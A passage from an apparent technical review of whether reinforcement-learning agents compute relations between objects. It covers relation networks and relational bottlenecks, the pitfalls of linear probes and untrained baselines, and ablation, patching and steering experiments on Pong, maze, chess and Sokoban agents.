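Box-World agents handled longer chains, but self-attention can fail when the number of objects changes. In *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*, Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated three-fingered robot to move one cube to a target position, with two other cubes as distractors. The network received the target as an extra object with a tag that identified the cube to move.

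Their linear relation network compares each object only with this goal:

z = LayerNorm(f(Σ g(o_i, o_g)))

Here o_i is the description of a cube or finger, o_g is the description of the goal, and g is a small network that processes each pair (o_i, o_g). The module adds up the results, applies a learned linear function f, and rescales the output so that its spread stays the same however many objects there are. The policy chooses its action based on z. With nine cubes and three fingers, g runs 12 times. A version that compares all pairs among the 12 objects and the goal, including each with itself, runs g 13² = 169 times. The computation needed for self-attention also grows with the square of the number of objects.

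Both versions learned to push and lift cubes almost perfectly, and performed as well with up to nine distractors. The agents with self-attention learned more slowly and less reliably. They failed completely with more than two extra cubes, and did badly even when the researchers removed cubes. A search over more than 550 settings did not fix this. The cause may be that attention weights have to add up to 1. If the right cube has a score of 4 and each distractor a score of 1, the right cube's weight is 0.91 with two distractors but 0.69 with nine.

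Attention does not always fail in this way. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot that had learned to stack a given number of blocks could stack one more without further training. Mambelli and colleagues describe the system's module as equivalent to self-attention, but note that the system relied on a hand-designed sequence of training tasks and became less successful as the tasks changed.

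The linear network also has to derive a relation that its module g never computes directly. Pushing a cube requires the position of the robot's fingers relative to the cube, but g compares fingers only with the goal and cubes only with the goal. Mambelli and colleagues infer that the later layers combine the two, as in (finger − goal) − (cube − goal) = finger − cube. This is plausible, but g doesn't have to compute a difference. It could instead copy a finger's absolute position into its output and ignore the goal.

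The researchers plotted the length of g's output vector for each kind of pair over the course of an episode. Longer vectors have more influence on the sum. The vectors for the fingers and the target cube were long, and those for the distractors were much shorter, so the network had apparently learned to filter the distractors out. The researchers also suggest that the cube-goal relation "might be correlated with the cube-goal distance", but they give no measured correlation. Because the distance shrinks over a successful episode, any quantity that changes steadily during the episode would seem to track it.

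The reward also depended on this relation much more directly than the score in Pong does. One term rewarded bringing the cube closer to the goal. Removing it did no harm, but the essential term measured how much the cube overlapped its target, which also depends on their relative position.

### Returning the ball but not scoring

In Pong, comparing objects through attention can slow learning. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used an image-segmentation network to pick out the ball and paddles from six hand-marked frames. A world model, a network that predicts how the game will continue, learned from 100,000 steps of play, and the policy trained on its predictions. They compared a policy that used attention with a plain network that received the same object information in one long list.

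Both policies took about equally long to learn to return the ball, and their games grew longer over the first 50,000 steps. The plain network then learned to win points, which shortened its games again, while the attention policy was much slower to do so. Zhang and colleagues think attention makes a policy slower to change what it learned first. Another possible explanation is that winning points requires precision, because the scoring zones at the ends of the paddle are so narrow. The researchers did not test which explanation is right.

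Attention can still support good play in Pong, since Derstroff and colleagues' transformer with absolute coordinates eventually matched their plain network. Zhang and colleagues' world model also used attention between objects, so even their plain policy received information from objects that the model had already compared. The policies differed in how quickly they learned to turn that information into moves.

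### Passing on only the comparison

Self-attention and linear relation networks encourage comparison, but both can also pass on an object's own properties. Self-attention carries them in its values, and the relation network's function g can copy them, so the policy can still learn rules about particular colours or places. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) describes designs intended to prevent this. It defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations pass from perception to the rest of the network. Unlike a concept bottleneck, a relational bottleneck needs no names or labels.

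In these designs, the relation between objects x and y is usually an inner product, φ(x)·ψ(y), where φ and ψ are learned encodings. CoRelNet computes this number for every pair of objects and passes on only these numbers, so pictures of a dog, a cat and the same dog produce much the same pattern as pictures of a plane, a car and the same plane. *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (Altabaa, Webb and colleagues, 2023) presents the Abstractor, which keeps the queries and keys of self-attention but replaces the values with "symbols", learned lists of numbers that identify an object without describing it.

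In supervised tasks, architectures built to compare objects can generalize far better than standard ones. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which compares each new object with those in its memory and keeps the objects' descriptions separate from the part of the network that makes decisions. When training on simple pattern rules left out 95 of 100 objects, only the ESBN applied the rules well to those 95. Altabaa and colleagues gave 64 random objects an arbitrary order and trained networks on half of the pairs. The Abstractor learned to order new pairs, while a plain network could not. The standard CoRelNet also failed, because it encodes both objects in the same way and the product of their encodings is therefore the same in either order. It succeeded when the two objects were encoded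 separately.

Signed distance in Pong needs separate encodings too, because it changes sign when the objects are swapped. If the paddle's encoding is (y_p, 1) and the ball's is (1, −y_b), their dot product is y_p − y_b. But separate encodings can also produce values that aren't relations. If the second encoding is (1, 0) for every object, the product is y_p, the paddle's absolute height. Webb and colleagues note that products of separate encodings can approximate any function of two objects, which includes functions that ignore one of them.

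Few studies seem to have tested these designs in reinforcement learning. Dulberg, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*, trained agents by reward to select a requested number of items and then stop. All 30 runs of the ESBN reached 66 per cent accuracy for every number from 1 to 10, compared with 25 of 30 runs of a standard recurrent network and 3 of 30 runs of a transformer. Of the three, only the ESBN also succeeded with requests for 11 to 15 items.

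However, the researchers loosened the ESBN's bottleneck by also giving the part that makes decisions direct access to the current count, and they first trained a separate module to count to 15. A simpler model did even better with only the list of items and a number measuring how similar the current count was to the requested one. Providing that number amounts to supplying the relation by hand, so the experiment is as much evidence for hand-supplied relations as for learned ones.

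*Relational-Grid-World* (Kucuksubasi and Surer, 2020) tested a related design called PrediNet, which selects pairs of objects and measures how far apart they are on a set of learned scales. PrediNet performed about as well as self-attention in a simplified Box-World with at most two locks, and in a new grid game. Its advantage was that the researchers could extract the relations explicitly. Neither study tested a game like Pong, where the policy has to act on exact distances.

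### What an attention weight leaves out

Zambaldi and colleagues present their agent as interpretable because its attention weights can be drawn as arrows between objects. In one head, each key in Box-World attended mostly to the locks it could open. Since a key and its lock have the same colour, the head might only have been matching similar pixels. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with arbitrary codes instead of colours, and again found that keys attended to their locks and locks to their keys.

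A weight shows where information came from, but not what the information was or what the network did with it. In another head, keys gave most of their weight to the agent's pixel. Zambaldi and colleagues suggest that this may provide a measure of relative position, but the same weight would appear if the head copied the agent's absolute position, or if later layers ignored the result. Altabaa and colleagues describe the output of self-attention as an "entangled mixture" of relations and the properties of objects. If the network subtracts one position from another, it usually does so after applying the weights. From the second round on, a region's list already contains information from other regions, so an arrow to a lock may carry information about something other than the lock.

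A head's weights can be misleading even when its scores are exact distances. Suppose a head in Pong scores each object by its signed distance from the paddle, divided by 16. With the paddle at 120 and the ball at 104, the paddle scores 0 and the ball scores 1. After softmax, the ball's weight is 0.38 if the opponent is at 100, but it falls to 0.02 if the opponent moves to 40, even though the ball and paddle haven't moved. Altabaa and colleagues recognize that softmax can hide relevant information in this way, and they allow designers to replace it.

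*Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (2024) describes a later design that uses one calculation to select an object and another to compute the relation to it. The attention weights, which select the object, would therefore not show the relation.

The attention arrows in Box-World are more convincing than most because they are consistent with the agent's success on new levels. But Zambaldi and colleagues did not establish that the agent's moves depend on the attention head that links keys to locks. They could have tested this by disabling the head, as other researchers have done in chess-playing networks.

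## What have probes found inside trained policies, and what can they prove?

Researchers have to find the part of a network that computes a relation before they can disable it. The usual tool is a probe, which tests only whether the relation can be decoded from the network's activations. A probe can easily succeed for the wrong reason, so its score means little without suitable baselines. Researchers have studied the internals of agents that play Atari games, navigate mazes and play chess.

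### How a probe can find a distance that the network never computes

Suppose one linear probe recovers the paddle's height from a network's activations h as w_p·h + b_p, and another recovers the ball's height as w_b·h + b_b. Subtracting the second from the first gives (w_p − w_b)·h + (b_p − b_b), which is also a linear probe and estimates the signed vertical distance between the two objects. A linear probe can therefore recover this distance even if the network uses the two heights for separate purposes and never compares them.

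The precision of the estimate is more informative. The usual measure is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the probe accounts for. It equals 1 minus the variance of the probe's errors divided by the variance of the quantity. The ball's height has a standard deviation of about 45 pixels, so its variance is about 2,025. Suppose the paddle's height varies as much, and the probes for the two heights make independent errors of typically 5 pixels, which is a variance of 25. Each probe then has an R² of 1 − 25/2,025, or about 0.99.

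When we subtract one estimate from the other, the error variances add up to 50. If the paddle moved independently of the ball, the distance between them would have a variance of 4,050, and the R² for estimating it would still be 0.99. But good play keeps the paddle near the ball, which reduces that variance. If it is only 100, R² falls to 1 − 50/100, or 0.5.

Researchers could therefore fit a third probe directly to the distance. Whether a score above 0.5 would show that the network encodes the distance in addition to the positions depends on how they fit the probes. If they fit all three by least squares on the same frames, the distance probe's weights are exactly the paddle probe's weights minus the ball probe's, so the direct probe always gets the same score as the subtraction. If they fit the position probes on other frames, such as random play, the direct probe can do better just by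 scaling down its estimates. Multiplying the noisy difference by two thirds cuts the error variance from 50 to 33 and raises the R² to 0.67.

A direct probe therefore has to score above an R² of 0.67. A probe with an R² of 0.9 would have an error variance of 10, which is lower than the two estimated heights could give. That would be evidence that the activations encode the relation in addition to the positions, but only if the errors in the two heights are independent. If the network places the whole scene too high or too low, both estimates are off by the same amount, and the errors cancel in the subtraction even though the network has not compared the heights.

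### Why untrained networks can pass

A probe's high score may also have nothing to do with training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity from a network with random weights if the network is wide enough.

Their proposition concerns random features whose products approach a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel, as the number of features grows. If the kernel can express the quantity of interest, then for any error ε and any probability below 1, enough random features will, with at least that probability, allow a linear read-out with a mean squared error of at most ε. Intuitively, each random unit responds to the input with its own curve, and a weighted sum of enough different curves can approximate almost any smooth function, including signed distance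 and a graded version of alignment.

The proposition doesn't specify the required width, so the researchers ran a simulation with two hidden quantities, each between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves converted these quantities into inputs for a small ReLU network. When the untrained network had about 100 units, a probe on it reached an R² close to 1, matching the R² for a network trained to report the two quantities.

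They propose three further tests. The first, reverse predictivity, predicts the activations from the quantities and measures how much of the activations' variance this explains. Untrained networks levelled off at about 0.2 on this test, while trained networks 1,024 units wide scored 0.78, or 0.99 if training also penalized large weights. The second, spectral concentration, measures whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the quantities. The third fits the probe under one set of conditions and tests it under another.

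Kutluozen and colleagues then applied these tests to image networks, using drawings of four people and two animals in two visual styles. A linear probe on DINOv3, a large network trained on images without labels, recovered the figures' positions with an average R² of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.33, but this doubled to 0.66 when the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights instead of fixing it in advance. An untrained baseline can therefore score poorly simply because its probe wasn't tuned.

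The two networks differed more clearly on the other tests. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one. When the drawing style changed, the correlation between estimated and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

A low score on these tests rules out the claim that the chosen quantities dominate a network's activations, but even a high score does not prove it. A low reverse score also would not show that a distance is unimportant, because a policy could rely on a distance that it encodes along a direction with little variance.

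Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration also cannot distinguish a relation from its parts. The paddle's height and its signed distance from the ball together determine the ball's height, so those two numbers predict the activations exactly as well as the two heights do. The transfer test would at least show whether a distance probe fitted to rallies in the upper half of the Pong screen still works in the lower half.

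### Better targets and baselines

Alignment is a better probe target than signed distance because a linear probe cannot compute it directly from the two heights. A probe for alignment still needs an untrained copy of the network as a baseline, since even random ReLU units transform the input nonlinearly, which makes alignment partly decodable.

The probe also has to beat guessing. When the paddle and ball are at random heights, they are aligned only about a tenth of the time, so a probe that always answers "not aligned" is right about 90 per cent of the time. A probe with 95 per cent accuracy still makes half as many errors as that.

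The choice of frames also matters when probing a Pong policy. A policy that copies the opponent's paddle has to encode whether the two paddles are level. In ordinary play, the policy's paddle is level with the opponent's at nearly the same times as it is level with the ball, so a probe could be detecting either relation. Testing the probe on frames from the version in which the opponent stops moving would show which one it detects.

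### Object positions in Atari agents

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, worked out where 22 games store their state in the console's memory and used the stored values as labels for probes. Pong's six labels cover the two scores and the positions of the ball and both paddles. They mainly compared ways of learning from images without rewards, but an appendix also reports probes of PPO agents trained for 50 million frames.

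Each probe was a linear classifier that chose among the 256 values that a byte of memory can hold. It learned from 35,000 frames, and the researchers tested it on 10,000 others. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification and falls with both false alarms and misses. These are the averages over each game's labels:

| Game | Always guessing the most common value | Untrained network | PPO agent |
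|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Seaquest | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Average of 22 games | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The PPO agents' activations did worse than the untrained network's in 20 of the 22 games, equally well in Asteroids and better only in Tennis. The same image network scored 0.78 on average, and 0.87 in Pong, when the researchers trained it on the labels, so the architecture was not the obstacle. Some of the largest shortfalls came in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the PPO agent that supplied the frames never scored a point. But the activations also did worse in Pong, where the agent that supplied the frames averaged 21, the highest possible score.

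A Pong agent with such low probe scores may still have learned the relation. The classifier has to predict the exact value, so an estimate one pixel off counts as wrong. An estimate of the ball's height with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5 pixels has an R² of 0.99, but it is within half a pixel of the true height only about 8 per cent of the time.

A policy that has learned the relation may also discard the positions. Suppose the network in the earlier example, where the distance has a variance of 100, kept only the signed distance. A linear probe could account for only about 1 per cent of the variance in either height. The network would fail a test for positions even though it held the number it needed to play well. Anand and colleagues did not probe for distances, and they describe their results on PPO agents as preliminary.

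### Does reward teach an agent the state it needs?

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, built tasks in which he could calculate both the best possible score and the internal quantity that the agent should track. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few possible states as it receives symbols. In the parity task, for example, the state is "even" or "odd", depending on the number of 1s so far. At each step, the agent has a one-half chance of getting to choose the symbol; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

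The policy was a 128-unit recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Allchin trained it with PPO, then fitted a linear probe to predict the machine's current state. He measured the probe's recovery, (a − m)/(1 − m), where a is the probe's accuracy and m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. He also trained the same kind of network on the correct states to check that it could represent them. He says a task has a "perception gap" if the network can represent the state but the probe's average recovery over five training runs is below 0.5.

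Of 153 randomly generated automata, 106 had a perception gap. In another 21, the probe recovered the state but the policy scored less than 85 per cent of the best possible result. In the remaining 26, the probe recovered the state and the policy scored high.

Most of the gaps persisted when Allchin changed the probe or the data. With a small neural network in place of the linear probe, 103 of the 106 gaps remained. With data from random play, which removes any bias from the situations the agent prefers, 102 remained for the linear probe and 100 for the neural one.

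The gaps were most common in automata like parity, where no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. In these automata, the agent has to keep track of the whole sequence, because recent symbols alone never determine the state. Gaps appeared in 86 of 103 such automata, compared with 20 of 50 others.

The training method also mattered. On a task that requires counting in threes, the probe performed at chance on a policy trained with A2C, a simpler algorithm than PPO. With five times as much training, the A2C policy's probe did as well as PPO's. On the parity task, the extra training made no difference. So a probe may fail because the policy had too little training or a weak algorithm, as well as because the task is difficult.

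Policies reached 85 per cent of the best score on 28 automata, and the state was decodable in 26 of them. The other 2 were among the 106 automata with gaps. This gives some support to inferring from good performance that a policy represents a quantity internally. However, the random automata apparently offered few shortcuts, while Pong offers an obvious one in the opponent's paddle. An automaton's state also summarises past symbols, which makes it a different kind of quantity from a relation between objects.

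### The distance to a goal

In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) probed an agent that used images to navigate a maze of nine rooms. The probe's target was the length of the shortest path to the agent's goal. Walls block the direct route, so subtracting coordinates would not give this length.

The agent learns a critic, which scores actions with the function φ(s, a)·ψ(g), where s is the state, a is the action and g is the goal. Training raises the score if the agent later reached g and lowers it if g is a random state from the agent's experience. A separate policy network learns to choose actions with high scores. A linear regression predicted the shortest path with lower test error from φ(s, a) than from the features of an untrained image network or of TD3+HER, an established method for learning to reach goals. The researchers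 report these errors in a graph.

The critic's training largely explains this result. The critic's ideal score is the logarithm of the discounted probability of being at the goal, minus a term that depends only on the goal. If the agent reaches the goal in n steps and stays there, and each step discounts the probability by a factor γ, this probability is γⁿ and its logarithm is n·log γ. With γ at 0.99, each extra step lowers the score by about 0.01.

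For a given goal, ψ(g) is therefore a direction along which φ(s, a) encodes the number of steps to that goal. This holds only approximately, because real agents take detours and do not always stay at the goal. But unlike the reward in Pong, the training objective itself requires the representations to encode something close to a distance.

The function φ also doesn't receive the goal, so a probe on φ alone can recover the distance only to a fixed goal, and that distance depends just on the agent's position. Recovering the distance between two moving objects, such as a ball and a paddle, would be a harder test. The features belong to the critic, so the experiment doesn't show what the policy network encodes.

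### Maps and distances in navigation agents

Other navigation studies show how much a network's internal representations depend on what it has to output in training. Grid cells are neurons in mammals that fire at many places in an environment, arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Neuroscientists think these cells help animals plan direct routes. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, found units with similar patterns in a recurrent network. According to DeepMind (2018), which carried out the research, it first trained this network to work out its own location, mostly from movement signals.

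The network's training target was its position. The grid-like units show that training on position can produce an orderly code for space, but they don't show that reward alone would produce one.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), the researchers supplied no such target. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a point defined by its displacement from the start. The agents could sense only their own movement, and their networks had no components designed for mapping. They succeeded about 95 per cent of the time in new environments. They followed walls, took shortcuts and used memories from about 1,000 steps back. The researchers found maps of the environment in the agents' memory, as well as units that detect collisions.

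This task depends on where the goal is relative to the agent. If the goal is 5 metres east and 3 metres north of the start, and the agent has moved 2 metres east and 1 metre north, it still has to go 3 metres east and 2 metres north. The agents' success suggests that they compute this remaining displacement in some form. The maps are evidence that the agents record their surroundings, but such a record does not by itself give the direction to the goal.

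In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) found signs of distance in the activations of a maze agent. An actor-critic agent learns both a policy and an estimate of future reward. This one sees a 19-by-19-tile maze from its own viewpoint and has to find an invisible goal. A pretrained image network processes the view. Each of 16 visual features then triggers a chain of units that fire one after another, which gives the agent a memory of when it last saw that feature. Two more layers turn this memory into a move.

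The researchers correlated the activations at each pair of locations in the maze, rather than fitting a probe for distance, then averaged the correlations for pairs with the same displacement. Similarity fell as the distance between locations grew, most clearly in the first layer after the chains.

This pattern can arise without the network ever calculating a distance. Suppose each unit responds most strongly when the agent is at one preferred location, and its response falls off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 tiles. If the preferred locations cover the maze evenly, the similarity between the activations at two places D tiles apart is exp(−D²/16), which is 0.78 at 2 tiles, 0.37 at 4 tiles and 0.02 at 8 tiles. The similarity depends on distance even though each unit responds only to the agent's location. That distance is also between places the agent occupies at different times,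 not between two objects in the same scene.

Results from another agent in the study suggest that a maze agent does not need such a code. This agent had a standard recurrent memory, called an LSTM, and received richer visual input. It reached the goal in 93 per cent of episodes, compared with 86 per cent for the agent with chains, but most of its layers showed no strong relationship between similarity and displacement.

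The chain agent depended on its internal encoding of its location. Lin and colleagues shuffled the output weights of the 32 units that carried the most information about the agent's location, all in the first layer after the chains. The average episode then lengthened from 1,065 frames to 2,794. Shuffling the output weights of the 32 least informative units had no such effect.

### Relations between chess pieces

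The research on chess comes closest to probing for relations between objects. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. AlphaZero's training included no human games and did not encourage human-like play or activations.

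How much such a result proves depends on the concept. Material balance, for example, is the total value of one side's pieces minus the other's, which is a weighted sum that a linear probe could recover from the network's input. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it to attack. No weighted sum over individual squares can express this relation among three pieces. If a linear probe can decode pins from a network's activations, the network must have combined information about several pieces, though an untrained network might do some of this by chance.

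The researchers also tracked the concepts through training, which helps separate the effects of learning from those of architecture. Many concepts became decodable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. If the architecture alone made them decodable, they would have been decodable from the start.

AlphaZero also gets more guidance than a Pong agent. Its network learns from who wins and from imitating moves chosen by a search through possible continuations. Relations that emerge under this training might not emerge from Pong's reward alone.

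### Has anyone probed the agents that lost their relation inputs?

The studies looked for different things, and few of them were relations between objects:

| Study | What the researchers looked for | Relation between objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Positions of single objects, scores and other game variables | No |
| Allchin | The state of a hidden automaton | No |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | Shortest path from the agent to its goal | Only between the agent and a place |
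| Banino and colleagues | A code for the agent's own location | No |
| *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* | Maps of the surroundings and collision detectors | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Similarity of activations at different locations | No |
| *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* | Human chess concepts | Yes, for concepts that involve several pieces |

None of them probed the SCoBots agents that played without relation inputs, so this work doesn't directly support the inference that those networks recomputed the relations.

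These networks would be fairly simple to probe, since each has only two hidden layers of 64 units. The probe should target alignment between the ball and the player's paddle rather than their signed distance, which can already be read from the input coordinates. If a linear probe predicted alignment much better from the trained network than from an untrained copy, and still did so when the opponent stopped moving, the network would very likely be computing something close to the relation.

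A probe's failure to decode alignment would be harder to interpret, because a policy that just follows the ball needs only the signed distance. It could act on the relation at every step without making alignment linearly decodable.

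## Does the policy act on the relations found inside it?

Researchers can test whether a policy acts on a relation that a probe has decoded by disabling units inside the network, replacing activations with those from another scene, or shifting activations in a chosen direction.

### What each intervention can show

A small Pong network could have a "ball above" unit, ReLU(y_p − y_b), and a "ball below" unit, ReLU(y_b − y_p). Setting the "ball above" unit to 0 would stop the paddle from rising but still let it descend. A specific failure like this is better evidence that the policy acts on the relation than a lower score, because almost any damage to a network lowers its score.

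Internal ablation can do damage unrelated to the information a unit carries. If a unit's output varies between 90 and 110 during play, setting it to 0 removes that variation, but also removes a constant of about 100 that later layers have always received. The policy may then fail even if the variation never mattered. Setting the unit to its average, 100, or copying its value from a randomly chosen frame controls for this, because it removes the information but keeps the output in its usual range. Soligo and colleagues' grid experiment, which set a group of weights to −50, did not include this control.

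The opposite error occurs when a network computes the same relation in more than one place. If two groups of units both compute the distance to the ball and the policy needs only one of them, disabling either group alone won't change its behavior, even though the policy acts on the distance. Researchers therefore have to disable all the suspected groups together before concluding that the policy doesn't need the distance.

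Activation patching replaces part of the network's activations in one scene with those from another. The new values are ones that the later layers have met before, though perhaps not in that combination. With well-chosen scenes, patching can also distinguish a relation from the location of a single object. Suppose the paddle is at 120 and the ball at 104, so the paddle should move up. A researcher copies in one component's activations from a scene with the paddle at 70 and the ball at 90, then repeats the test with a scene that has the paddle at 130 and the ball at 150. In both of these scenes the ball is 20 pixels below the paddle. The policy's move depends on what the component carries:

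| What the component carries | Patched from paddle 70, ball 90 | Patched from paddle 130, ball 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | Down | Down |
| Ball's height | Up | Down |
| Paddle's height | Down | Up |
| Nothing the policy uses | Up | Up |

For example, if the component encodes only the ball's height, the first patch makes the policy act as if the ball were at 90, which is still above a paddle at 120.

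A long enough steering vector pointing in almost any direction may change the policy's move, so the control is a random vector of the same length.

### Three neurons that play Pong

In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Atari agents whose three convolutional layers kept fixed random weights. These layers turned the last four frames into 3,136 features, and PPO trained only the two 64-unit layers after them and the output layers. One Pong agent reached +19.2 with only 3 of the 64 units active in the first of those two layers. When Norton trained the convolutional layers too, Pong agents had 58 to 64 active units in the same layer.

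Norton used the Fisher ratio to measure how well each of the three neurons separates the agent's moves. The ratio compares how much a neuron's average output differs between moves with how much its output varies within each move. It was 0.72 for neuron 42 and 0.80 for neuron 47, but only 0.014 for neuron 54. Disabling neuron 54 still cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4, so the agent depends on it even though its activity barely distinguishes one move from another.

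Norton's explanation is that neuron 54 represents value, the network's estimate of future reward. A PPO network has a policy output, which chooses moves, and a value output, which helps train the policy. Both outputs depend on the same three neurons, and neuron 54's activity correlates with the value estimate (0.516).

This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent picks the move its policy output rates highest and doesn't use the value output to choose. Disabling neuron 54 can therefore lower the score only by changing what reaches the policy output. Neuron 42 correlates with value almost exactly as strongly, at 0.513, so the correlation doesn't explain what is special about neuron 54.

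Neuron 54 may matter only in combination with the others. The Fisher ratio examines one neuron at a time, so it can miss a neuron that carries half of a relation. Suppose one neuron carried the paddle's height and another the ball's. A good player keeps the paddle near the ball, so the paddle's average height is almost the same when it should go up as when it should go down. The paddle neuron would have a very low Fisher ratio, but without it the policy could not compare the two heights. Alternatively, neuron 54 may normally have a large output, and removing it disrupted the next layer. Setting the neuron to its average output would help distinguish these explanations, but Norton does not report that test.

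Norton also did not test whether any of the neurons tracks the distance between the ball and the paddle, as the analysis covers only moves and value. Norton did not change the opponent's behaviour either, so the agent may have been following the opponent's paddle.

The experiment does show that untrained features can preserve enough information for expert play. The features need not contain the relation itself. If they preserve the heights of the ball and paddle, a trained neuron can subtract one from the other, because it computes a weighted sum of all 3,136 features. Even a single linear classifier, which Norton fitted to the random features from about 155,000 frames, predicted an expert's moves with 90.9 per cent accuracy using about a third of the features. A linear probe's success at predicting a Pong player's moves is therefore weak evidence that training created anything in the layer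 the probe reads.

Not every set of random features worked. In a harder version of training, where the game repeated the agent's previous action more and more often, only 3 of about 20 frozen networks passed an early screening. Those that passed ended with 5, 7 and 11 active neurons and scored +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7, respectively. The three-neuron agent trained without repeats, so it could in principle have memorized a sequence of moves. This is less of a concern because another frozen agent with three active neurons trained with repeats and scored +15.2.

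Norton presents another ablation as confirmation that the active neurons are necessary. Disabling all of them reduced every Pong agent's score to −21, whether the agent had 1 active neuron or 64. But disabling them leaves the later layers with almost the same input in every frame. A policy that always picks its top-rated move then keeps pressing the same button, so any agent that relies on input from the game would fail.

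The same test is more useful in Freeway, where holding "up" throughout earns about 65 per cent of the best score. One frozen agent scored 22.0 with its four active neurons and 21.9 with all four disabled, so its score did not depend on them, even though they responded to the game. Counting active neurons could not have revealed how this agent differed from another, whose score fell from 20.8 to 0 when its five active neurons were disabled.

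### Keeping some directions and randomizing the rest

Information may also be spread over so many units that disabling any single one would reveal little. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead intervened on directions in a recurrent network's memory. Their agent searches for a goal in a 10-by-10 maze and sees only the 3-by-3 patch around itself. When it reaches the goal, it restarts the same maze but keeps its memory. It typically needs about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a good route, after which its memory goes through the same cycle of states on every trip.

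The researchers looked for the directions in the memory that correlate most strongly with the shape of the agent's route. They then took the memory of an agent that had settled on a route and copied it into an agent at the start of its search:

| Memory at the start | Typical steps to settle on the route |
|---|---|
| Empty | 250 |
| Full copy | 50 |
| Copy with only the route-related directions kept and the rest randomized | 50 |
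| Copy with only the route-related directions randomized | 250 |

The comparison between the last two rows is good evidence that unfamiliar activations alone did not cause the harm. The route-related directions were a small part of the memory, so if random values were harmful in themselves, randomizing everything else should have hurt the agent more than randomizing those directions. But the agent still solved the maze quickly when everything else was randomized. So the route-related directions contain what it needs, and the other directions cannot adequately replace them.

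Li and colleagues describe the memory as preserving "relational" structure, but they mean relations between routes, in that similar routes produce similar cycles in the memory. The directions they edited could encode the goal's location, its displacement from the start or a list of turns, and the experiment does not distinguish between these. They ran this intervention on only one kind of agent, although they found similar correlations in several others.

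### Moving the goal inside the network

An edit is easier to interpret when activations correspond to places on a map. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent from Langosco and colleagues, who also ran the CoinRun experiment. The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

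About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers found by inspection that 11 of these channels have high values where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from another maze, then checked which move the mouse preferred where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The same-place swaps control for the disruption caused by mixing two mazes, so the difference shows that the mouse acts on the cheese location encoded in these channels.

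The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of 32,768 activations to +5.5. The mouse then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The average probability of each correct move along the path to a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese to the chosen square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. An experiment that only disabled the 11 channels might therefore have underestimated how much the mouse depends on the cheese's location.

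The edits changed the location of a single object, but there is separate evidence that the policy acts on a relation. The researchers predicted whether the mouse would go to the cheese from three distances, two of which were between the cheese and the point where the paths separate. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. Later layers presumably combine the cheese's location with the mouse's, but the researchers did not find or edit the place where this happens.

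### Editing a plan for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The right push depends on where the box is relative to the target, the walls and the player. Two groups studied agents with the same design, a recurrent convolutional network called DRC. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each move.

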